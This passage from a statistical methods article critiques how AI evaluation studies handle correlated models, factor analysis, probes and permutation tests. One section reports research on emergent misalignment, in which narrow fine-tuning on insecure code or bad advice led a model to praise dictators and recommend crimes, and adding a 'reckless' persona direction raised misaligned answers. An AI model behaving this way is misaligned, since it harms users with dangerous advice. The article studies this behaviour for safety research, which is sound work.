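Whether size reduces the disadvantage is harder to answer. Romanou and colleagues report no reliable evidence that it does, because the interval for β3 includes zero. But the interval is too wide to rule out a large effect. At its upper end, a tenfold increase in size would more than eliminate the gap of 0.37, and at its lower end, the gap would more than double. The published accuracies show the following gaps between English and the original language, in percentage points:

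| Family | Smaller model | Gap | Larger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 8B | 9.2 | 70B | 9.2 |
| Aya Expanse | 8B | 16.5 | 32B | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 9.2 | 27B | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 16.3 | 70B | 10.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 8B | 9.6 | 32B | 7.3 |

The larger model had a smaller gap in four families and the same gap in the fifth. The five changes in the gap average 0.07 when converted to log odds and divided by the difference in model size, close to the published β3 of 0.08. A t-test on these changes gives p = 0.02, but a sign-flip test with five families cannot give a p-value below 0.0625.

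The mixed model may also understate how much the gap between languages changes with size, because its data include language models with fewer than one billion parameters. These models probably score not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing in either language, so the gap between their two scores can only be small. It is therefore plausible that the gap shrinks modestly as models get larger, but testing this properly would require more families with models of several sizes.

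## A general ability factor extracted from benchmark scores

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others too. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman saw the same pattern in people's test results and attributed it to a single general ability, which he called g. Researchers now extract a similar factor from tables of benchmark scores. They have to estimate this factor before they can use it in a regression, whereas they can enter model size directly because developers publish it for many models. The usual test of how many factors a table contains treats every row as independent, but the rows in these tables are AI models, many of them related.

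### From a table of scores to a factor

A researcher puts the scores in a table with models in rows and p benchmarks in columns, then rescales each column to an average of zero and a variance of 1, so that the total variance is p. Principal component analysis chooses weights for the columns, with squares that add up to 1, so that the weighted sum has the largest possible variance. This sum is the first component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue of the table of correlations between benchmarks. The second component is the weighted sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to p, so the first eigenvalue divided by p is the first component's share of the total variance. A benchmark's loading on a component is its correlation with that component.

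If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, then

first eigenvalue = 1 + (p − 1)r

The first eigenvalue has the same formula as the design effect, because both describe the variance of a sum of correlated quantities. If five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.7, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.8, or 76 percent of the variance. Each benchmark's loading is √(3.8 ÷ 5) = 0.87, and the other four eigenvalues are 0.3 each.

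Factor analysis is a close relative that separates what benchmarks share from what is particular to each one:

score on a benchmark = loading × factor + specific part

In the example, the factor accounts for 70 percent of the variance, compared with 76 percent for the principal component, which also includes some of the variance specific to individual benchmarks. The gap is largest when there are few benchmarks, so percentages from the two methods are only roughly comparable.

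### A dominant first factor in three samples

The earliest of three studies, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), used results on 12 tests for 3,862 models, downloaded from the Hugging Face website in March 2024. Many of the models were slight variations of each other, so Ilić and Gignac removed those with nearly identical scores, and then those with similar names and the same number of parameters, which left 591. The general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Removing duplicates less strictly left larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, which gave very similar results. Some related models may still have remained in the sample of 591, because fine-tuned versions of the same base model can have quite different names.

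*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. A month later, Krakauer applied principal component analysis to the 19 models that had scores on all five of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance.

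In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in test scores. The figures for AI models are higher, but Krakauer's sample runs from Llama 2 70B to o1-preview, and some models in that range are much worse than others at everything. Such a wide range raises all the correlations, so the higher figures do not show that ability is more general in AI models than in people.

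### Horn's parallel analysis

Random data also have a first eigenvalue above 1, because some columns correlate by chance and the analysis picks out the combination that benefits most. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn published in 1965, estimates how large the eigenvalues would be from chance alone:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real correlations.
2. Fill a table of the same size with independent random numbers and compute its eigenvalues.
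3. Repeat step 2 many times, for instance 500.
4. Find the 95th percentile of the first noise eigenvalues, of the second ones, and so on.
5. Keep the first factor if its eigenvalue exceeds the first of these thresholds, then compare the second eigenvalue with the second threshold, and stop at the first failure.

The null model in step 2 assumes that the columns are unrelated and that the rows are independent. Researchers want to test the first assumption and usually take the second for granted. Krakauer shuffles the real scores instead of drawing random numbers, but shuffling removes the similarity between models in the same family just as completely.

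For n independent rows, the largest noise eigenvalue is approximately

(1 + √(p ÷ n))²

With 20 variables and 60 independent models, the largest eigenvalue expected from noise alone is (1 + √(20 ÷ 60))², or about 2.5. If the 60 models are really 15 sets of four identical copies, the table contains only 15 different rows and the largest noise eigenvalue is about 4.6. A second or third factor with an eigenvalue of 3.5 would then exceed the 2.5 threshold, although chance could easily have produced it.

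Models in a family are rarely identical, so clustering usually reduces the effective sample size by less than it would if they were. A chance correlation between two benchmarks depends on products of scores, so Moulton's formula gives its design effect if the intracluster correlations of the two benchmarks replace those of the factor and the errors. If both intracluster correlations are 0.58, sixty models in six families of ten give about as much information as 15 independent models.

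The general factor survives this correction easily. The table assumes an extreme case in which each sample is worth only ten independent models:

| Sample | First eigenvalue | Largest noise eigenvalue, all models independent | Largest noise eigenvalue, sample worth 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 591 models, 12 tests | about 7.9 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| 156 models, 10 benchmarks | about 7.5 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

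Claims about how the factor changes over time are much weaker. Krakauer grouped models by release date and used four benchmarks. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance for eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 percent for four models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. Krakauer interprets the fall as growing specialisation but says that four models are too few to confirm it. With only four models, the first component would explain about 60 percent of the variance on average even if scores on the four benchmarks were unrelated.

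A better null model simulates benchmarks that are unrelated to one another, but on which models from the same family resemble each other as much as they do in the real data. For each benchmark separately, the researcher draws one random number per family and adds a random deviation for each model, with the two variances set to match that benchmark's intracluster correlation. Another option is to subtract each family's average from its models' scores and repeat the factor analysis, which tests whether the same factor also appears within families.

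### Six behavioural traits in AI agents

Later factors matter more in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (September 2026), a study of how agents behave. Zhao, Gao and colleagues collected 345,667 public records of agents at work and analysed a sample of 27,803, which covered 80 models and 12 types of task. They used a language model to label each step as planning, reasoning, executing and so on, which gave 211 functional features, such as how often planning follows an evaluation. A word-counting program gave another 107 linguistic features, such as the percentage of words that are "we". They then used a mixed model to remove the average effects of the task and of the harness, the software through which a model acts as an agent.

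The features had to pass three tests in turn:

- **Stability:** when Zhao and colleagues split a model's records for one type of task into random halves, the two halves had to agree, with a reliability of at least 0.7. Of the 318 features, 179 passed.
- **Consistency:** models that scored high on a feature in one type of task had to score high in others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3. This left 118.
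- **Discrimination:** differences between models had to account for at least 10 percent of the remaining variance. This left 79 features, 31 functional and 48 linguistic.

Zhao and colleagues used parallel analysis with independent rows of normally distributed noise, and kept two functional factors and four linguistic ones. They named the functional factors planful (stating plans at nearly every step) and deliberate (analysing each observation before acting). The linguistic factors are talkative (writing in full sentences), responsible (using words such as "we" and "please"), energetic (narrating with phrases such as "let me check") and absolutist (using words such as "never" and "always").

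None of the three tests checks whether the models are independent. The published scores cover 78 models from only 11 developers, with 18 from OpenAI and 14 from Anthropic. The intracluster correlation within developers, calculated from those scores, is about 0.47 for planful and 0.21 for deliberate. For two features that are both as correlated within developers as planful, the 78 models provide about as much information as 25 independent ones. This raises the largest eigenvalue expected from noise from 2.7 to 4.5 for the functional features and from 3.2 to 5.7 for the linguistic ones.

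The published loadings imply eigenvalues of about 21.6 and 2.6 for the two functional factors before rotation, a step that redistributes variance between factors to make them easier to interpret. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds what random data of the same size would produce, which is about 4.5 here, with 25 rows. The first factor passes easily, but the second would probably fail. However, that threshold is too strict for a second factor when the first is so large. The first factor accounts for 70 percent of the variance, so only the remaining 30 percent could produce a second factor by chance, which lowers the threshold to roughly 0.3 × 4.5, or 1.4. The second eigenvalue is above this, so the data probably have a second dimension.

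A more serious problem is that many features overlap by definition. If a model's steps often contain reasoning, reasoning will also often follow planning, follow execution and appear in the middle of a task, all of which are separate features. Similarly, the linguistic features include "I", all personal pronouns and all pronouns. Such features would correlate even if models had no traits, so independent columns of noise are a poor null model for them. The researcher could instead shuffle records among models within each task and harness, then recompute every feature and factor. Any factor that appeared after this shuffle would come from the definitions.

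The labels are also unreliable. The labelling model and a person both labelled 56 steps, and their agreement was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The functional factors depend on these two labels, so they may reliably describe how one language model labels text without measuring what a person would call planning or deliberation.

The absolutist factor has the weakest support. Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, leaving out one type of task each time, and describe this factor as the least stable. Four of the 78 models account for more than half of the variance in its scores, whereas the null model assumes normally distributed data without such outliers. Claude Opus 4.5 appears to be in the table twice, with and without a date in its name. The two entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on the other five factors,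 but by 3.0 on the absolutist factor.

Dependence between models also affects the study's correlations. The following p-values show what would happen if the sample were worth 25 models for these comparisons as well:

| Correlation | Value | Published p | p with 25 independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible and release date | −0.68 | < 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Energetic and release date | −0.53 | < 0.001 | 0.006 |
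| Planful and release date | 0.42 | < 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Planful and task success | 0.38 | < 0.001 | 0.06 |
| Talkative and release date | −0.36 | < 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Deliberate and release date | −0.24 | < 0.05 | 0.25 |

Newer models almost certainly use the "we" and "please" style less. The claim that stating plans directly helps models succeed is much less certain, since developers whose models state plans may also make better models.

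A null result is also less certain when the models are not independent. Zhao and colleagues gave the models a personality questionnaire and found almost no relationship with behaviour. For example, self-reported extraversion had a correlation of 0.07 with the energetic factor (p = 0.58), which they compare with about 0.30 in people. The published p-values imply about 65 models, so the 95 percent interval is −0.18 to 0.31 even if all of them are independent. If they were equivalent to only 25 independent models, the interval would be −0.33 to 0.45, which is compatible with the human figure.

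### Matching one factor to another

A researcher who finds a factor in AI data may want to know whether it is the same as one found in people, or in another part of the same data. The usual measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = sum of (a × b) ÷ √(sum of a² × sum of b²)

Here a and b are an item's loadings on the two factors. By convention, researchers treat two factors as the same if φ is at least 0.95 and as similar if it is between 0.85 and 0.94.

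The coefficient is often high for unrelated factors, because the formula does not subtract the average loading. Suppose four items have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on one factor and 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on the other. The order is reversed, yet φ is 0.96. The φ between planful and deliberate, calculated from the published loadings, is 0.79, although they are supposed to be different traits. Both functional factors had a φ of at least 0.97 whenever Zhao and colleagues left out a type of task. That is still good evidence of stability across tasks, but all 12 repetitions used largely the same models. Leaving out one developer's models at a time would test whether the factors depend on particular model families.

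φ is also biased upward when each analysis produces several factors, because the researcher has to match the factors across analyses and normally chooses the pairing with the highest φ.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) built a permutation test that allows for both biases. They asked 37 language models to answer questionnaires as individual Lithuanian employees, using the profiles of 100 people from a survey of 263. For each model, they extracted three factors per questionnaire from the simulated answers and matched them to the factors in the human answers. Then, 500 times, they shuffled the item labels on the model's loadings, matched the factors again and recomputed φ.

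| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

Work engagement has the highest φ, but the evidence of a match is much weaker than for work performance. For work performance, the factor analysis failed for seven models, and the results for the other 30 were all significant.

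A likely reason for the high baseline for work engagement is that nearly all the items measure much the same thing, so their loadings are similar and shuffling them changes little. The simulated answers made this worse, as a general factor accounted for 8 to 12 percentage points more of the common variance in the models' answers than in the human ones on all four questionnaires. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the high baseline to the questionnaire's 17 items and three factors, but this cannot be the main reason, because the work performance questionnaire has 18 items and three factors and a baseline of only 0.37.

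The permutation test also ignores dependence between items. Items in the same subscale resemble each other, and shuffling single items breaks up the subscales. The test can therefore give a small p-value when a model only separates three broad topics, which is weak evidence that it reproduces the human structure in detail. Shuffling items only within subscales would test whether the model matches the human structure at that finer level.

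### Ability, size or release date

A general factor that passes every statistical test may still not be an ability. Whether a measure reflects what it is supposed to measure is called construct validity. The factor could instead reflect model size or recency, since some AI models are much larger or much newer than others. These alternatives have no close equivalent in human testing.

Krakauer tested whether progress over time explains the factor by subtracting a straight-line time trend from each benchmark's scores. Release date explained between 47 percent (GSM8K) and 72 percent (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. Without the trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent, and parallel analysis still kept only that component. Progress over time therefore does not fully explain the factor. But developers release small and large models at the same time,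 so the 77 percent could largely reflect model size.

Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that factors from ordinary factor analysis are often proxies for model size. It proposes a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and these capabilities and measurement error influence scores. On results from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, the proposed model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately than an approach based on principal components. The improvement in fit is harder to judge than the improvement in prediction, because standard measures of fit assume independent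 observations and the leaderboard contains many fine-tuned versions of the same base models.

Whether a researcher should adjust for model size depends on the claim being tested. If larger models are better at everything because size increases a general ability, we would expect the factor to correlate with size, and adjusting for size removes part of that ability. If the claim is that general ability is something beyond size, the adjustment is necessary.

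The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor can also arise without any single ability behind it. Suppose models differ independently on thousands of small skills, and every benchmark draws on a random 80 percent of them. Any two benchmarks then have a correlation of 0.8 because they share most of their skills, and the first principal component of ten such benchmarks explains 82 percent of the variance. Shared training data could create a similar overlap.

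The factor also depends on which benchmarks the researcher includes. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models an abstract reasoning test with images, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. The models' combined score on three neuropsychological tests correlated at 0.86 with the same average, with a 95 percent interval of 0.50 to 0.97. That interval assumes the ten models are independent, but they come from only six developers.

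Predicting the results of held-out models is a more demanding test of the factor than the share of variance it explains, provided that those models are not close relatives of the ones used for fitting. The researcher leaves out one developer's models, estimates the loadings from all the others, scores the omitted models on half of the benchmarks and predicts their results on the other half. Nguyen and Fithian did the equivalent with METR's task families. If the factor predicts no better than size and release date, it adds nothing to them. Kearns's test on new benchmarks shows that the estimated capabilities carry over to other tasks, but not whether they carry over to other families of models.

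## A direction learned from a model's activations

A general ability factor comes from a model's scores, but researchers can also look for factors inside the model. For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations. Each response's tokens have distinctive activations. One test used layer-10 activations for more than 10,000 tokens from 50 responses to MMLU questions by the small model R1-Qwen-1.5B. A simple classifier identified which response a held-out token came from with over 90 percent accuracy, compared with 2 percent for guessing.

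### Probes and grouped cross-validation

A linear probe predicts a property of a response from a weighted sum of its activations:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The x's are the d activations for one token, or their averages over the response, and the w's are weights fitted to labelled examples. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far a response lies along it. Each response gets one score, so a researcher can use the score as a factor in a regression, for example to test whether "recklessness" explains which responses are harmful.

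Suppose a researcher trains a probe to test whether activations partway through a response predict that the final answer will be wrong. Every token in a response has the same label, right or wrong. Five-fold cross-validation fits the probe on four fifths of the data and tests it on the remaining fifth, repeating until each fifth has been the test set. If the researcher splits the tokens at random, about 80 percent of each response's tokens are in the training data each time. The probe can then match a test token to its response and output that response's label without learning anything about errors. If half the responses are right, and the probe matches 90 percent of test tokens to their responses and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is 95 percent.

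A linear probe has enough freedom to do this. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can normally separate d + 1 points whatever their labels, and R1-Qwen-1.5B has well over 1,000 activations per token, while there are only 50 responses.

Grouped cross-validation fixes the test by keeping all tokens from a response in the same fold. The group should be the prompt if several responses share a prompt, or the template if the prompts come from a few templates. Nguyen and Fithian likewise held out whole families of METR's tasks.

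Grouping does not increase the number of independent observations. With 50 responses, the standard error of the accuracy can be as high as 7 percentage points, however many tokens each response has, so an accuracy of 60 percent may not be distinguishable from guessing. Grouping also doesn't stop the probe from learning the peculiarities of the responses in its training data, so extra tokens from the same responses can make the probe worse. Using one token or one average per response is often a reasonable alternative.

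### A persona subspace that predates the training

Fine-tuning, or further training, on a narrow dataset can change a model's behaviour far outside that dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code also praised dictators and recommended crimes, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) argues in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that such training draws on a persona the model could already represent. The evidence comes from one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 5,120 activations per token in each layer.

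Nadaf learned the persona from the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning:

1. The model writes a response under a neutral instruction.
2. The model reads this response twice, once after an instruction that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that describes the speaker as carefully cautious.
3. The researcher subtracts the "cautious" activations from the "reckless" ones and averages the difference over the response. The words are identical, so the difference reflects the description of the speaker.
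4. The researcher repeats this with 12 pairs of descriptions and keeps the four directions that capture most of the differences.

The four directions and all their combinations form a subspace. Nadaf built one for each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and measured how much they overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for identical subspaces. The average overlap was 0.513. Random four-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, so the persona subspaces overlap 657 times as much as random ones would.

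That baseline is very easy to beat. Subspaces built in the same way from contrasts in style, such as formal and casual writing, overlapped by 0.801, more than 1,000 times the chance level. The overlap of 0.513 therefore shows that the domains share something, but that could be writing style. To check this, Nadaf compared the persona directions that the domains share with the corresponding style and topic directions, and found overlaps of 0.182 with style and 0.097 with topic. Most of the persona subspace is therefore distinct from both, although the overlap with style is still more than 100 times the chance level.

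The main experiments changed the subspace and measured the effect on behaviour. After fine-tuning on bad advice in one domain, an average of 27.7 percent of the model's responses to 83 unrelated prompts were misaligned, according to another language model that acted as the judge. Nadaf then repeated the fine-tuning while subtracting each activation vector's component within the subspace:

new activations = x − sum over directions of (x · q)q

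where x is the vector of activations, the q's are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, and x · q is the score of x along q. None of the resulting model's responses were misaligned. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised misalignment from zero to as much as 45.4 percent, while a random vector of the same length had no effect.

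These differences are far too large to be chance, but their interpretation is less certain. A random subspace carries little of the model's activity, so removing it may change almost nothing. Nadaf did not run a control that removed an equally active subspace. The responses became more coherent when the persona was absent, which is evidence against general damage to the model. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have prevented it from learning the bad behaviour at all, not just from extending it to other subjects.

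### Responses, prompts and a minimum of 0.008

The 27.7 percent comes from 2,100 responses. Three fine-tuned models each answered eight standard questions 50 times each and another 75 prompts four times each, so the eight questions account for 57 percent of the responses. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, so Nadaf treats the prompt as the unit of inference. The resulting 95 percent interval runs from 21.3 to 34.6 percent, about as wide as an interval from 170 independent responses.

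This choice mattered in another experiment, which prevented fine-tuning from changing the model's weights along directions that earlier misaligned models had in common. The outcome was the log probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones. It fell by 0.541 (p = 0.033) when Nadaf treated every test item as independent, and by 0.647 (p = 0.052) when the prompt was the unit. Both p-values are one-sided, and two-sided ones would be roughly twice as large. Both tests also compare the effect with zero, although applying the same constraint to random weight directions produced a reliable fall of 0.149. About a quarter of the fall may therefore come from constraining the weights along any directions, not these in particular.

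With only the eight standard questions, even a perfectly consistent effect could not reach significance after correction for seven tests. A sign-flip test over eight prompts has only 2⁸ = 256 arrangements, and reversing every sign gives an equally extreme result, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008. The correction requires p below 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

A single exception among the questions raises the minimum p-value further. At the strongest dose that Nadaf had planned for, the model with the added persona was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of the eight questions, by 36 points on average. The sign-flip p-value is then at least 4/256, or 0.016, and a test that counts only which model was worse on each question gives 18/256, or 0.07. Asking each question 5,000 times instead of 50 would change neither figure, but including the other 75 prompts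 removes the problem.

Nadaf also tested whether a measured factor explains why some prompts change more than others. For each of 75 prompts, the factor was the effect that the first step of fine-tuning on insecure code would have on the prompt's log-probability margin. It correlated at almost 0.8 with the change after further training. But when Nadaf measured the factor again with the same code presented as teaching material for a security course, the new values correlated at 0.99 with the original ones. The factor therefore mostly measures how easily a prompt's margin moves under either kind of training. The original framing had a larger first-step effect on 69 percent of prompts (p = 0.0001), but the difference was about 7 percent of the shared effect. It did not appear in the judged responses, where models trained on the teaching version were misaligned at least as often as those trained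 on the original.

### Why a fitted direction beats random ones

Nadaf saved the persona subspace before training the models used to test it. If a researcher instead fits a direction to the same responses used to test it, the direction will appear to explain those responses even when the activations contain no information about them.

Suppose 100 responses each have 5,120 activations that are noise with a variance of 1, and a researcher labels a random half of the responses harmful. The simplest way to learn a direction is to subtract the harmless group's average activations from the harmful group's. For each activation, this difference has a variance of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. The squared differences add up to about 205 over 5,120 activations, so the difference has a length of about √205 ≈ 14.3. The two groups are therefore about 14 standard deviations apart along the learned direction, even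 though the labels are random.

Along a random direction, the groups typically differ by about 0.2 standard deviations, so a comparison with 1,000 random directions would give p = 0.001 even for a factor made of noise. Shuffling the labels but keeping the original direction does not help, because the groups would then typically differ by only about 1.4. If the researcher fits a new direction after each shuffle, the difference is about 14 every time, and the p-value correctly shows no effect. Correlations between real activations make the excess smaller but do not remove it.

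Other kinds of processing can create similar artefacts. Nadaf compared the activation shifts in three fine-tuned models after subtracting a component common to all three. The remaining shifts had a similarity of 0.90, whereas chance would give 0.014 for unrelated directions. But when Nadaf applied the same subtraction to shifts from random weight changes, their similarity was 0.11, about eight times the chance value. The subtraction makes unrelated shifts resemble each other, so 0.11 is the appropriate baseline, and 0.90 is still far above it.

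### Testing on new clusters

If there are enough clusters, the simplest remedy is to fit the direction on some and test it on others:

1. Divide the prompts, scenarios or other clusters into a fitting set and a test set.
2. Choose the layer, the token position and any tuning settings using only the fitting set, with grouped cross-validation.
3. Fit the direction on the whole fitting set and save it.
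4. Score the responses in the test set.
5. Test the relationship between score and outcome with the cluster as the unit, for example with a clustered standard error.

If clusters are too scarce to set aside, cross-validation can use each one for both purposes in turn. The results from different folds are then no longer independent, because the fits share training data, and a permutation test has to repeat the entire analysis:

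1. Write down every step from the raw data to the final statistic, including how the folds are made and how settings are chosen.
2. Run these steps on the real labels.
3. Shuffle the labels in a way that respects the clusters.
4. Run every step again on the shuffled labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and compute the p-value as the share of results at least as high as the real one, counting the real result once.

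Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, combined new test data with refitting. They asked whether activations reveal how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question. In one example, researchers send reminder letters to randomly chosen households to estimate how smart meters affect electricity use. Households that cannot install a meter also reduce their use, because the letters contain energy-saving tips. This evidence challenges the assumption that the letters affect electricity use only through the meters. The same evidence is irrelevant to whether the letters work by pressing landlords to renovate, so the right label for that question is "wrong target". The benchmark has 49 such pairs of prompts that differ only in the question. A pair counts as a success only if the probe labels both prompts correctly.

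The probe's training data consisted of 144 other prompts, eight in each of 18 scenarios. For each scenario, Kong and Li chose a random permutation of the four possible labels and applied it to all eight prompts, so every "favours" in one scenario might become "unresolved". Prompts within a scenario that had shared a label still did, a resemblance that shuffling the labels one at a time would have removed. But the labels no longer meant the same thing across scenarios. They then refitted the probe and tested it on the unchanged 49 pairs.

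The real probes succeeded on 21 pairs for Qwen2.5, 21 for Qwen3 and 18 for Llama 3.1. None of 1,000 shuffles did as well for any model, so p = 0.001 in each case. A classifier based on word and character frequencies succeeded on four pairs, and a classifier based on Qwen2.5's scores for the four answer options succeeded on eight. The activations therefore contain information about how the evidence relates to the question, but the experiment does not show that the models use it when they answer.

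### Repeating the selection as well

A researcher who compares several probes and reports the best one also has to repeat that choice after every shuffle. In their main tests, Kong and Li fixed the probe's only tuning setting in advance, so they had no choice to repeat. When they chose the setting by grouped cross-validation instead, the number of successful pairs for Qwen3 rose from 21 to 29. Shuffles with a fixed setting would not be a fair comparison for the 29. They repeated the selection after each shuffle only in an analysis of Qwen2.5 that also held out each type of causal problem in turn. That probe succeeded on 20 pairs, again with p = 0.001.

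*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) shows what can happen when a researcher leaves this step out. Alve used wrist activity monitors to predict which of 55 people had depression. The data contained 788 week-long windows. A person here corresponds to a response, and a window to a token. One analysis used a prediction method fixed in advance, and another chose among eight. Both measured success as the probability that a person with depression receives a higher score than a person without. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the fixed method achieved 0.928.

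Alve simulated data with no effect to see how much choosing among methods affects false positives. With 40 people and eight methods to choose from, a permutation test that kept the chosen method fixed gave false positives in 24 percent of simulations. Repeating the choice after every shuffle lowered this to 4 percent. These rates appear to be six and one false positives out of 25 simulations, so they are imprecise, but the excess is expected in theory. In another simulation, tests that treated each window as independent rejected 70 to 80 percent of true null hypotheses. Resampling whole people still rejected 10 to 17 percent, because it ignores the uncertainty from fitting the model.

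In the real data, repeating the selection raised the average after shuffling from 0.502 to 0.564. This comparison, which Alve calls exploratory, is weak evidence. It uses only 23 shuffles, and the paper also reports an average paired increase of 0.044, which does not match the 0.062 difference between the two averages. If the selection uses only training data, the average should stay near 0.5, so the increase could be chance or an artefact of combining scores from different methods. No shuffled value reached the real one in either version, so both p-values are 1/24, or 0.042, and the conclusion did not change.

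Labels can also enter an analysis in a less obvious way, through how the folds are made. Alve originally gave each fold a similar share of people with depression, and reused those folds after shuffling the labels. The average after shuffling was then 0.471 instead of about 0.5, which made the real result look more exceptional than it was. The remedy was to make new folds from each set of shuffled labels.

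### Random and matched directions

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used several kinds of controls in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They learned directions intended to represent risk-taking and added them to the activations of four models while the models played two gambling games and answered two personality questionnaires. Some directions came from instructions to take or avoid risks in a game, some from descriptions of personalities, and some from the model's own choices in the games.

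To judge the effects, Kocielnik and colleagues added eight random directions of the same length to each model. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random effect. The threshold is high because eight directions give an imprecise estimate of that standard deviation. They did not test against zero because averaging over 20 experimental conditions makes even trivial effects statistically significant.

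Directions learned from task instructions passed this test in 11 of 16 combinations of method, model and game. But one of the instructions told the model to "flip as many cards as possible", so the direction might represent large quantities instead of risk. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore learned 12 shortcut directions from contrasts that reproduce such surface features. They learned one of these by contrasting "Always turn over many cards" with the same sentence about few cards. Neither sentence mentions risk, but this direction changed behaviour in the card game about 1.5 times as much as the direction from the risk instruction.

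After the researchers removed all 12 shortcuts from the task-instruction directions, those directions kept only 32 percent of their effect on behaviour (95 percent interval 18 to 47), which no longer exceeded the effects of random directions at any dose. Directions learned from the models' own choices kept 74 percent. Comparison with random directions alone could not have revealed this difference, because a shortcut direction also has a much larger effect than a random one. Turning over many cards is how a player takes risks in that game, so the correction may remove part of the real effect, and the result does not prove that the instructions had nothing to do with risk.

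Each comparison removes a different rival explanation:

| Comparison | Rival explanation it removes | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among single tokens | The probe is only guessing | The probe recognises responses it has seen |
| Labels shuffled by cluster, with the whole analysis repeated | The probe has fitted accidents of the data | Another property, such as length or style, varies with the label |
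| Random directions of the same length | Any change of this size would alter behaviour | The direction carries more of the model's activity, or represents something else |
| Random inputs put through the same processing | The processing creates the result | The real inputs share an unrelated feature |
| Matched style, topic or shortcut directions | That particular feature explains the result | A feature that nobody has built a direction for |

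The comparison also needs enough random directions. Nadaf used one random subspace for each test, and the smallest p-value from a comparison with one random draw is 1/2. Nineteen draws would allow a p-value of 0.05. One draw is more informative than this suggests, because small random subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space are much alike. However, the reported intervals cover only variation between prompts.

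### When every p-value is at its minimum

Kocielnik and colleagues also tested whether directions that change behaviour are distinct from directions that change questionnaire answers. Directions of the same kind were much more closely aligned with each other than with those of the other kind. Two directions changed behaviour and five changed answers, so there are only 21 ways to assign the labels. The real assignment gave the largest separation in all four models, and the p-value for each was 0.049, very close to the minimum possible value of 1/21. In a check with four directions, two of each kind, there are only three distinct ways to divide them, and the p-value was about 1/3 for all four models, again the minimum.

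The real labels gave the best possible separation in both tests, but the p-values were 0.049 and 0.33 because they depend on the number of directions, not on how well the directions separate. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore tell readers to rely on the size and consistency of the separation and not to treat the p-values as evidence.

Agreement between the four models cannot make up for having so few directions. The models are not four independent tests, because the same methods and largely the same texts produced the directions in each one, so we cannot multiply their p-values to get about 0.000005. If we relabel the directions the same way in all four models and average the separations, there are still only 21 assignments, and the p-value is still 1/21.

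Even counting 21 ways to choose two of the seven directions overstates the evidence, because the directions come from only three families of methods. The two behavioural directions come from the model's own choices, three others from descriptions of risk-taking people, and two from broader personality profiles. Keeping each family together leaves three ways to choose the family that changes behaviour, so p cannot be below 1/3. A researcher would need more than 20 families to get p below 0.05 when one family differs from the rest.

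## Brain recordings and training runs, where neighbouring points resemble each other

Neuroscientists also use a language model's activations as a factor. They record a person's brain activity while the person reads or listens to a text, give the same text to a model, and test whether the model's activations predict the recording. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a moment later, so the observations are autocorrelated. Observations from a training run are also autocorrelated, because a model changes little from one saved checkpoint to the next.

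### How many independent points a series contains

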